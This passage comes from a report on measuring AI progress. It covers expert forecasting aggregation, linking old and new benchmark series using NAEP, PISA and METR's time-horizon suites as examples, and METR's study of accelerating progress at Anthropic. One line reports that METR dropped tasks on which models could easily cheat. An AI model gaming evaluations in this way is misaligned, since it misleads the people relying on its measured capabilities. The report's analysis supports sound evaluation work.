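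These criteria are precise, but they reflect how people thought of general intelligence in 2020. Developers have little reason to test new models on an old video game, and the Loebner Prize no longer exists. The forecasts therefore depend partly on when someone chooses to run the tests and how strictly Metaculus interprets the criteria. The forecast date could remain in the future after most researchers have stopped caring about it, or the criteria could be met before any system is general in the ordinary sense.

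Forecasters also join and leave. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which keeps the median current, but this year's median may come from different people than last year's. An assessment could reduce this problem by tracking only forecasters who updated their forecasts in both years.

### One question, three experts

How an assessment combines its experts' answers can matter as much as whom it asks. The simplest method is to take the median, which a few extreme answers cannot move far. If three experts expect a development in 2035, 2045 and 2200, the median is 2045 but the mean is 2093.

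A second method, known as Delphi, uses repeated rounds. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and anonymous reasons for them, and then answer again. This helps when one expert knows something the others have missed. It can also produce agreement simply because people dislike being outliers, so an assessment should publish the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

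Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed a third method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. For each of these questions, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The calibration score compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, over N questions:

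calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here χ² has three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts cannot get a large weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Suppose an assessment asks three experts how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, AI agents will be able to run a small online shop for a month. It also asks each expert ten questions about recent test results they have not seen.

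| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the lower half | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| In the upper half | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the range | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| Information | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Weight | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Forecast for the shop | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The median forecast is 30%. After a second round, A might move to 55%, B to 40% and C to 25%, which would raise the median to 40%. Cooke's method, applied to the original answers, gives 0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 56%. It gives almost no weight to C, who gave narrow ranges but underestimated the models six times out of ten.

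The higher figure is not necessarily better, because ten questions are too few for stable weights. If just one of the three answers above B's range had fallen inside its upper half, B's weight would have risen to 36% and the combined forecast would have been 49%. Skill at predicting test results may also be a poor guide to skill at judging shopkeeping, so the known-answer questions should be as close as possible to the real ones.

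Experts' estimates have to be combined the same way every year if the results are to be compared. An assessment that reported the median one year and Cooke's figure the next would show a rise from 30% to 56% even if no expert had changed their opinion. An assessment should publish the plain median every year, and can add a weighted figure once it has enough resolved questions.

### What breaks a series of judgements

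Changing the members of a panel can move its median forecast even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 55 of 100 experts expect some development in 2055 and the other 45 expect it in 2040. The median is 2055. If ten people who expect it in 2040 replace ten members of the first group, the median falls to 2040.

A standing panel avoids most of this. Members serve for several years, and the organisers replace only a fraction of them at a time and calculate each year's change from people who answered in both years. Those who stay may still differ from those who leave, for instance by having more time or stronger views. Comparing the two groups' earlier answers would show whether this matters.

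The organisers can keep answers comparable from year to year by repeating a small set of core questions word for word. If they have to correct a question, they can give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half, then compare the answers to estimate the effect of the new wording. Judging by the AI Impacts results, that effect could be very large.

Keeping the wording of a survey question the same does not ensure that experts interpret it the same way. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. More than half of respondents thought that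 AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but respondents given the same definition evidently disagreed about whether current systems meet it. If experts apply stricter standards as AI improves, a series of their ratings will understate progress.

Fixed example cases can reveal whether the experts' standards have shifted. Each year, the panel would rate the same few records of AI systems at work, such as a conversation with a distressed customer, mixed with unlabelled records from new models. Suppose the panel rates a record from last year's best model 3.0 out of 5. A year later, it rates the same record 2.6 and the new model 3.2. The published rating has risen by only 0.2, but the new model is 0.6 ahead of the old one when both are rated in the same year. This correction assumes that the experts became stricter by the same amount across the scale. Using several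 fixed cases of different quality would help to check this. Graders could use the same technique for METR's tasks that depend on judgement.

Experts see the same benchmark results as everyone else, and this is the most difficult problem to remove. The OECD's experts deliberately used tests where they could, and other experts will have seen the charts even if nobody shows them. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems roughly doubled. Experts who had relied on the old score might then have raised their opinion of the model, and a benchmark index and an expert panel would have agreed only because they shared a source.

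A panel can limit this by rating unlabelled records before seeing any scores and by stating the evidence for each rating. It should spend most of its time on abilities that lack good tests, such as handling a negotiation or judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Expert opinion on these abilities adds information that the other measures lack, whereas on school mathematics it mostly repeats them.

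## Joining an old series to a new one

The method behind any long-running measure eventually changes, because tests saturate, testers replace faulty questions, software goes out of date, and analysts find mistakes in their calculations. Analysts then have to work out how much of the difference between the old series and the new one is progress. Linking means converting results from an old test or method to the scale of a new one, using models or tasks measured under both.

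### Four ways to make the join

The most dependable technique is a parallel run, in which testers measure the same models with both methods for a period. With n models, the average difference and its standard error are

d = (1/n) Σ (newᵢ − oldᵢ), SE = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If s is 4 points, four models give a standard error of 2 points and sixteen give 1. The analyst then adds d to the old scores. AI testers have an advantage over schools because a model can take both tests without getting tired or remembering the first. But adding d works only if the methods differ by about the same amount for every model. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, some models gained far more than others, so an average shift would have been wrong for most of them.

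Chain-linking needs less data. Statistical offices use it for price indices when the basket of goods changes. They calculate both indices for one overlap period, then continue the old index at the new one's rate of growth:

linked(t) = new(t) × old(overlap) / new(overlap)

If the old index is 120 in the overlap year and the new one rises from 100 that year to 103 the next, the linked index rises from 120 to 123.6. For a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI, the analyst has to add a difference instead of multiplying by a ratio.

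Chain-linking leaves the growth rate on each side of the join unchanged. This makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up, because two methods can disagree about growth as well as level, and the line will then bend at the join even if the real rate of progress stayed the same. Errors also build up, because a mistake in the overlap reading shifts every later value. Five joins with independent errors of 10% each leave a typical error of about 22%.

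Common-item linking is for tests that share some of their questions. Item response theory gives each test a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, so two scales for the same ability should differ only by a straight line:

θ(old) = A·θ(new) + B

Here θ is a model's ability. The shared questions have a difficulty b on each scale, and one standard method takes A and B from those:

A = SD(b old) / SD(b new), B = mean(b old) − A × mean(b new)

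Suppose three shared questions have difficulties of 100, 110 and 120 on the old scale and 0, 1 and 2 on the new one. Then A is 10 and B is 100, and a model with a new score of 2.5 gets 10 × 2.5 + 100 = 125 on the old scale. If the hardest question has leaked and its difficulty on the new scale is only 0.5, A doubles to 20, B is still 100, and the same model gets 150. Three questions are far too few, but a larger set is also at risk if many of its questions have leaked.

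The fourth technique is to recalculate the past with the new method, as Epoch does whenever it refits the ECI. This gives a consistent series, provided that the analyst still has the old data and the change affects only the calculation. If the tasks themselves have changed, somebody has to run the old models again. Recalculation also changes figures that governments may already have quoted. An assessment can deal with that by splitting the apparent change into two parts:

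apparent change = (this year's value − last year's value, recalculated) + (last year's value, recalculated − last year's value, as published)

The first bracket is progress and the second is revision.

Climate science has a working example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes its full assessments several years apart. Since 2023, a team led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has filled the gaps with a yearly update, the Indicators of Global Climate Change. The team keeps its methods traceable to those of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report and documents where it departs from them. For human-caused warming, the first edition gave the IPCC's published value, a repeat of the calculation for the same years with updated data and methods, and the value for the latest decade. Readers can therefore tell how much of the change comes from the revision and how much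 from further warming. AI assessments could copy this layout directly, but repeating old measurements would be harder because a model from 2023 may no longer be available, whereas temperature records from 1990 still are.

### The reading scores of 1986

Small changes in a test can have large effects on scores even when the questions stay the same. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. In January 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported inexplicably large falls in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986. An investigation into the falls had already delayed publication of the results by at least four months. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) found that 13-year-olds had improved slightly over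 the same two years, which made a sudden national failure to teach reading an even less plausible explanation.

NAEP had changed its test booklets and their timing. Pupils in 1986 met questions from 1984 in a different order and alongside different questions, and Zwick (1992) attributes the apparent fall partly to those changes. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the full investigation in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They summed up the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to Education Week (1990), the investigation concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The results were still not fully understood, and officials again decided not to report the 1986 figures.

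The harness, prompt and token budget are to an AI model what the test booklet is to a student. An assessment that reuses last year's questions with this year's software is doing roughly what NAEP did in 1986, when it reused old questions in changed booklets.

The investigators also advised NAEP to count new questions towards long-term trends only after using them in two consecutive assessments. That is sensible for a test that will last for decades, but benchmarks tend to saturate in one to three years. If a yearly AI assessment followed the advice literally, much of a test's useful life would pass before its new questions counted. The assessment could get most of the benefit by running new tasks on several models for a few months before counting them.

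The episode also damaged trust in results that might have been real. One speaker quoted by Education Week (1988) complained that an assessment does little good if people look for other explanations every time a result surprises them. The US Education Department planned studies to validate how the test was run. AI assessments face the same difficulty because a real acceleration in capabilities would at first look just like a measurement error.

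NAEP's lasting solution was to run two versions of its assessment. According to Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, one version kept the booklets and procedures of the mid-1980s to measure long-term trends, while the main version followed changes in what schools taught. The two versions sometimes gave different results. In science in 1996, the median boy near the end of school scored higher than the median girl on both, but the lead was about 60% larger on the long-term trend version once Kolen's figures are converted to comparable units. Kolen suspects this was partly because that version relied more on multiple-choice questions.

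Questions can change in difficulty even when a test stays the same. Kolen cites a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. A leaked benchmark question can also become easier without AI models becoming more capable. NAEP's analysts looked for questions whose difficulty had shifted sharply and left them out of the trend, and anyone linking AI benchmarks could do the same.

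Kolen also distinguishes between equating and weaker forms of linking. Equating works when the makers of two tests follow the same detailed specification, so that scores are interchangeable after a small adjustment for difficulty. If the content differs, linking requires much stronger assumptions, and the link may not hold in other years. He favours keeping a separate trend test and replacing a few of its questions at a time.

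Most changes to AI tests have been of the riskier kind, because test makers want the new tasks to be harder and more realistic. Keeping a test unchanged would not solve the problem for long either. One test can track the average reading ability of 13-year-olds for decades because that average changes very little in ten years, but frontier models can go from the bottom of a test's scale to the top between two editions.

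### PISA's link error

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds about every three years, accepts that its links are imperfect and adds their uncertainty to every trend. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the standard error of a change between two years as

σ(change) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + link error²)

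The terms σ₁ and σ₂ are the ordinary standard errors of the two scores. To estimate the link error, the OECD recalculates each country's earlier average with the new scaling, then measures how much the differences from the published averages vary between countries.

The link error for reading between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points. If a country's score had a standard error of 2.5 points in each year, the 95% margin of error on its change would be about 7 points without the link error and about 10 with it. A fall of 8 points would look significant only if the link error were left out. Between 2003 and 2018, the link error for reading was 7.77 points, which would widen the same country's margin to about 17 points.

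Testing more pupils reduces the ordinary errors but not the link error, which comes from the change in the test. Large changes are still clear. The OECD reported in September 2026 that average reading scores in its member countries had fallen by 28 points since 2015, which would be well outside the margin of error even with a link error of 7.77 points.

The link error cancels out of some comparisons. If a new scaling shifts every country by the same number of points, it does not affect the gap between two countries, or between boys and girls. A change of method could likewise leave the gap between the best American and Chinese models unaffected. But PISA's calculation covers only a shift. If the new method also stretches the scale, so that A in the linking formula is not 1, gaps change too.

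PISA doesn't recalculate its published results, which keeps the official figures stable. In 2015 it moved to computers, adopted a more flexible scaling model and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong, but it left the earlier results unchanged and used the link error to account for the difference. Recalculation suits AI better, because the data sets are small and changes of method are often large compared with a year's progress.

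The OECD also limits claims of acceleration by fitting a curved trend only for countries with at least five comparable assessments. Detecting a change of pace takes at least three readings. By the OECD's standard, a yearly AI report could not claim such a change until its fifth edition, unless it used the dated results of individual models between editions.

### How METR changed its tasks and software

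METR's move from its original suite, TH1, to TH1.1 in January 2026 is the best-documented join in AI measurement so far. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

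The new suite gave tighter estimates for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In the old suite it had timed people on 6 of 14 such tasks.

At the same time, METR moved its testing from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

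| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes, which is clearly right for the new tasks. On the old tasks, however, switching to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon by about a third and o3's by 17%, and both models did significantly better with Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task. The effect of the software therefore seems to depend on the tasks, although some of it may be chance variation between runs. If METR had tested the software only on the old tasks and subtracted the effect it measured, it would have over-corrected.

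METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some were too far from the frontier to matter, and the oldest (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) would have needed major changes to the software. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software, just before the developer withdrew both models.

The next table shows seven models with values from both suites, again in minutes. The last two columns are attempts to predict the new value from the old one.

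| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Predicted by a single ratio | Predicted by a link in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 83 | 95 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 90 | 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 133 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 278 | 439 |

The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The average ratio of new to old is 0.96, so a chain-link based on all seven models would leave the old series almost unchanged and miss nearly all of the changes to individual models. A link through one model would be worse, because the result would depend on which model was used. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an old horizon of 122 minutes. This becomes 52 minutes using the ratio for the later GPT-4 and 189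 minutes using the ratio for GPT-5, a difference of nearly two doublings.

Since horizons grow exponentially, it makes more sense to fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log h(new) = A × log h(old) + B

A least-squares fit to the seven models gives A = 1.261, which in minutes is the same as

h(new) = 0.346 × h(old)^1.261

The formula shortens horizons below about an hour and lengthens those above it. Its predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the single ratio. It also does reasonably well on GPT-4o, which was not in the fit, predicting 5.7 minutes where METR measured 5.

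The estimated pace of progress depends on A. If A is 1.26, one doubling on the old scale corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one, so every doubling time is divided by 1.26. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. Dividing by 1.26 gives 131 days, which is what METR found with the new suite. The match shows that the stretch in the scale is enough to explain the change, but it is not independent confirmation, because both figures come largely from the same measurements.

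METR describes progress as 20% more rapid under the new suite, and the doubling time is about 20% shorter. The change looks bigger as growth per year, which rises from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. An assessment that had chain-linked the two series in January 2026 would have shown growth of 4.6 times a year up to that date and, if the pace of AI progress had not changed, 6.9 times a year after it.

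### How far to trust the link

With only seven models, A could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.4, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the two versions of GPT-4. Fitting only the five models from 2025 gives an A of 1.03, and a single ratio of 1.23 then describes the join well. Applying that ratio to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 10 minutes, but METR measured 3.6. An organisation with access only to recent models would therefore have chosen a simple ratio with some confidence, and could not have noticed that it failed for older ones.

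The true link also may not be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fall in that range. A slightly different selection of tasks can move such a horizon a long way even when the model's performance barely changes. The formula may therefore stretch the whole time scale to account for a weakness in one part of it. Linking the models' abilities first and converting to hours afterwards would help avoid this.

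METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a slight change in what it measures. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what today's models can do, but in a trend series, the choice of tasks changed the measured growth by about as much as many claims of acceleration involve. The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

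For the whole period since 2019, METR joined the series by keeping the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and using new ones from GPT-4 onwards. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is only weak support for the join, because GPT-3.5 might also have scored lower on the new suite, in which case the joined series understates the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Converting every old value with the logarithmic link would instead give a doubling time of 155 days. But the link has no data below about 5 minutes, so there is no evidence for conversions such as 6 seconds to 1 second. The early values are best printed as a separate segment, with a visible gap.

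Under both suites, horizons doubled faster after 2023 than on average since 2019, whether the recent doubling time is 165 days or 131. The size of the difference is much less certain.

### The correction of March 2026

Five weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR found a mistake in its analysis and corrected it without running any model again. As METR (2026) explains, its program was supposed to find the curve that best fitted each model's successes and failures. Instead it maximised

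C × Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)] − β²

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task, S the observed rate, w the weight of the task and β the steepness of the curve. The sum measures how well the curve fits. The last term penalizes steep curves, and with C set to 10 it made every curve a little too flat. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A curve that is too flat lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones, so the mistake made growth look slightly too fast. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve drops to 50% near the longest tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction equals about five or six weeks of progress.

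This revision was easy because METR had kept the results of every run. The same post shows that the newest values are still sensitive to a few results on easy tasks. When METR assumed that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better results because the curve no longer had to stay flat to accommodate a few failures on easy tasks.

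Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

Such a model is a poor anchor. If an analyst linked METR's later task set, TH2, to TH1.1 through Opus 4.6 alone, the choice between 12 hours and 7 hours would shift the new series by three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress. Models in the middle of the old suite's range make better anchors, provided the new suite has enough tasks they sometimes fail.

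### Rules for publishing a joined series

An assessment should run the old and new methods side by side for at least one edition, on models from the whole range of the series. Covering the range matters more than the number of models tested. In METR's case, results from two old models showed an effect that was not visible in results from five recent ones. If the tasks and the software both change, the testers should run a few models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software, as METR did.

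Joining the two series requires access to old models after their developers have lost interest in them. Openly available models are the simplest anchors because the assessment can keep its own copies, but they usually trail the frontier, so they cannot anchor the top of the scale. For closed models, the assessment could ask developers for a frozen version that only testers can use. If that fails, it should run whatever tasks it has in preparation on the model before the model is withdrawn, even if the suite is unfinished. METR's joined series has a usable starting point in 2023 because METR ran GPT-4 at the last minute.

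Every published table should remain available as a vintage, meaning the values of a series as published at one date. For example, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes with TH1 and 320 with TH1.1, and Lewis, writing after the March correction, gave 293. A reader who saw only the first and last figures would see almost no change.

Mixing vintages distorts time horizons as it does the ECI. If one edition had printed GPT-5's old horizon of 138 minutes and the next had printed Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes, the increase would have looked like 1.2 doublings, but it is 0.6 when both models are measured with TH1.1. Every rate of change should therefore come from a single vintage, and last year's published figure should appear beside its recalculated value.

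METR already does much of this. Its web page offers both versions of the series and a dated list of updates. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR reports only that it corrected a regularization mistake affecting its measurements. An entry for an official series should also include every model's old and new values and the code version.

When a trend crosses a change of method, its stated uncertainty should include a link error. PISA's formula works for time horizons if they are measured in doublings. Suppose the best horizon has doubled three times in a year, and each of the two readings has a standard error of 0.4 doublings. The range for the doubling time is then 2.9 to 6.3 months. The logarithmic link between TH1 and TH1.1 adds an error of about 0.4 doublings for a single converted model, which widens the range to between 2.8 and 7.3 months. An assessment that left out the link error could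 report a slowdown or speed-up that was caused by joining the two series.

Finally, the assessment should decide in advance when to retire a test, and should retire it early. TH1.1 came out at the end of January 2026, and METR (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated in its progress report for February. Even after the March correction, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. METR did not publish the first results from TH2 until November.

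A simple rule would have two thresholds. Once the upper end of the best model's interval passes half the length of the longest task, the testers start work on a replacement. Once it passes the full length, they stop publishing a central estimate and give only a lower bound. With the longest task at about 30 hours, Opus 4.5 would have crossed the first threshold in December 2025, when its interval on the old suite reached 21 hours. TH1.1 brought that down to 12 hours, but Opus 4.6 then crossed both thresholds at once. The exact thresholds matter less than leaving enough time for the old and new tests to overlap, because a test that the best models have already exhausted can't link their results to the new series.

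## What the measures say about the same years, 2023 to 2026

The best released models started improving faster at some point between 2023 and 2026, but the date depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen faster since spring 2024, and METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2023 than it has on average since 2019. METR also found a speed-up inside Anthropic from October 2025, most clearly in models the company has not released. Training compute figures stop in mid-2025 and expert surveys are too infrequent, so neither can settle the question.

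### Year by year

The table compares the four measures. Lee took the time horizons from METR's chart in April 2026, after the March correction. The ECI scores all come from Epoch's 2026 edition. The rates are calculated from the levels above them. Ranges in brackets show the uncertainty where a published interval exists.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute (Epoch AI trend since 2020) | 5 times (4 to 6) | 5 times (4 to 6) | 5 times, to July only | No estimates |
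| Longest 50% time horizon (METR, TH1.1) | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | About 6 hours | 12 hours in February (5 to 66) |
| Doubling time since the previous year | 4.0 months | 3.6 months | 3.8 months | Too uncertain |
| Highest ECI score | 126.2 | 142.7 | 150.0 in August | 162.5 in June (159.3 to 165.8) |
| ECI points a year since the previous score | No earlier score | 16.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 (11 to 19) |
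| Median date for machines better at every task (AI Impacts) | 2047 | 2042 | No survey | No survey |

The time horizon grew by a factor of 8 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, so by these year-end readings its growth did not accelerate. The 2023 figure is the least reliable because it starts from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds, which METR carried over from its older suite. The other two are also rough. If the two readings for 2024 had a combined error of a factor of two, that year's doubling time could be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 months.

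Trends fitted to many models give a different impression because progress came in bursts. GPT-4 was a large step in March 2023, and then the frontier hardly moved for a year. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly that long, while no later model has led for much more than three months. A trend that starts in 2024 is steep because it begins near the end of this flat period. Before the March correction, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Much of that difference could be due to the starting point.

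The compute row repeats one long-run trend, so it could not show a change from one year to the next. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the 2025 gains in mathematics and science did not depend much on larger training runs.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. It fitted a line with one bend to the record scores up to December 2025. The line rose 8.1 points a year before the bend and 15.3 points a year after it, an increase of about 90%. Epoch's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace seems to have risen once and then held steady.

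The April date is odd, because the first reasoning models appeared only in September. The individual scores help explain it. The record rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 12.7 points in the six months to o1. A trend line that can change slope but can't jump will steepen before such a sudden rise. The date is therefore better read as "some time in 2024" than as a particular month.

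In a separate analysis of four capability metrics, Epoch AI found signs that 2024 brought both a one-off jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. For three of the metrics, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted any single metric about as well, though, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The fourth metric, from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

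The ECI's speed-up is smaller if the jump is left out. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record score rose by 19.8 points, or about 13 a year. That is about 60% faster than the 8.1 points a year before the bend, although the older rate comes from an earlier version of the index.

It is also unclear what caused the change. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and letting models reason at length. Epoch warns that, because these changes overlapped, its split between reasoning and other models is not clean.

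### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was contributing to that improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The newsletter thezvi quotes much of the study. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

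The main result is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's illustration that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

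That baseline begins at about the time Epoch says progress sped up, so METR is describing a second acceleration on top of the first. Infobae reports that METR gives two reasons why 1.9 could be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Anthropic's compute was still growing, and METR's statement does not cover other inputs. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Both could be right, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

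METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the rate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's statement, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that the people behind Claude Mythos Preview's main advances had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but would not explain why it lasted.

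The public evidence for the 80% is thin. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

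METR's stronger evidence is mostly secret. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic could redact anything and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR did still publish its finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

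### What released models can and cannot reveal

Outsiders can partly check METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up inside Anthropic against the company's released models. In Epoch's 2026 edition, Claude models gained 16.9 points from June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), or 13.5 a year. They gained another 15.6 by June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), or about 21 a year. The second rate is 1.5 times the first, with a range of 1.2 to 1.9 from the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone. Progress in Anthropic's released models therefore also sped up, but by somewhat less than METR found inside the company.

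The frontier as a whole did not speed up as much. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5, so some of the company's later gain only closed that gap. As Naam also points out, a company can double its pace while the record across all companies rises at its usual rate.

Internal models strengthen the case for an acceleration because they add data points after the bend. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated the speed-up at 1.7, and including newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi concedes that, with only released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

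That was a reasonable view in the spring. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend in its index, but placed the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, only 1 point above that trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, called Mythos a single data point and suggested that an unusually large training run might explain it. The estimated speed-up also depended on where the analyst put the bend in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an estimate of 1.86 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months later.

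Released models can also give the wrong rate if the delay before release changes. Suppose the public always sees what a company had some months earlier. Then

public rate = internal rate × (1 − yearly change in the delay)

with the delay measured in years. If internal models gain 24 points a year and the delay grows from two months to five over the year, released models gain only 18. If the delay shrinks back to two months the next year, they gain 30. Readers would see a marked acceleration although the company's research had kept the same pace throughout. A constant delay does no harm to the rate but hides any change for as long as the delay lasts.

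An assessment that covers only released systems measures how fast publicly available AI improves, which is what matters for many risks. But a steady public trend is weak evidence against an acceleration inside the companies, particularly when they are holding models back for safety reasons. METR's public tracker also covers only public models, and METR says it may skip some releases or measure them late.

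### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

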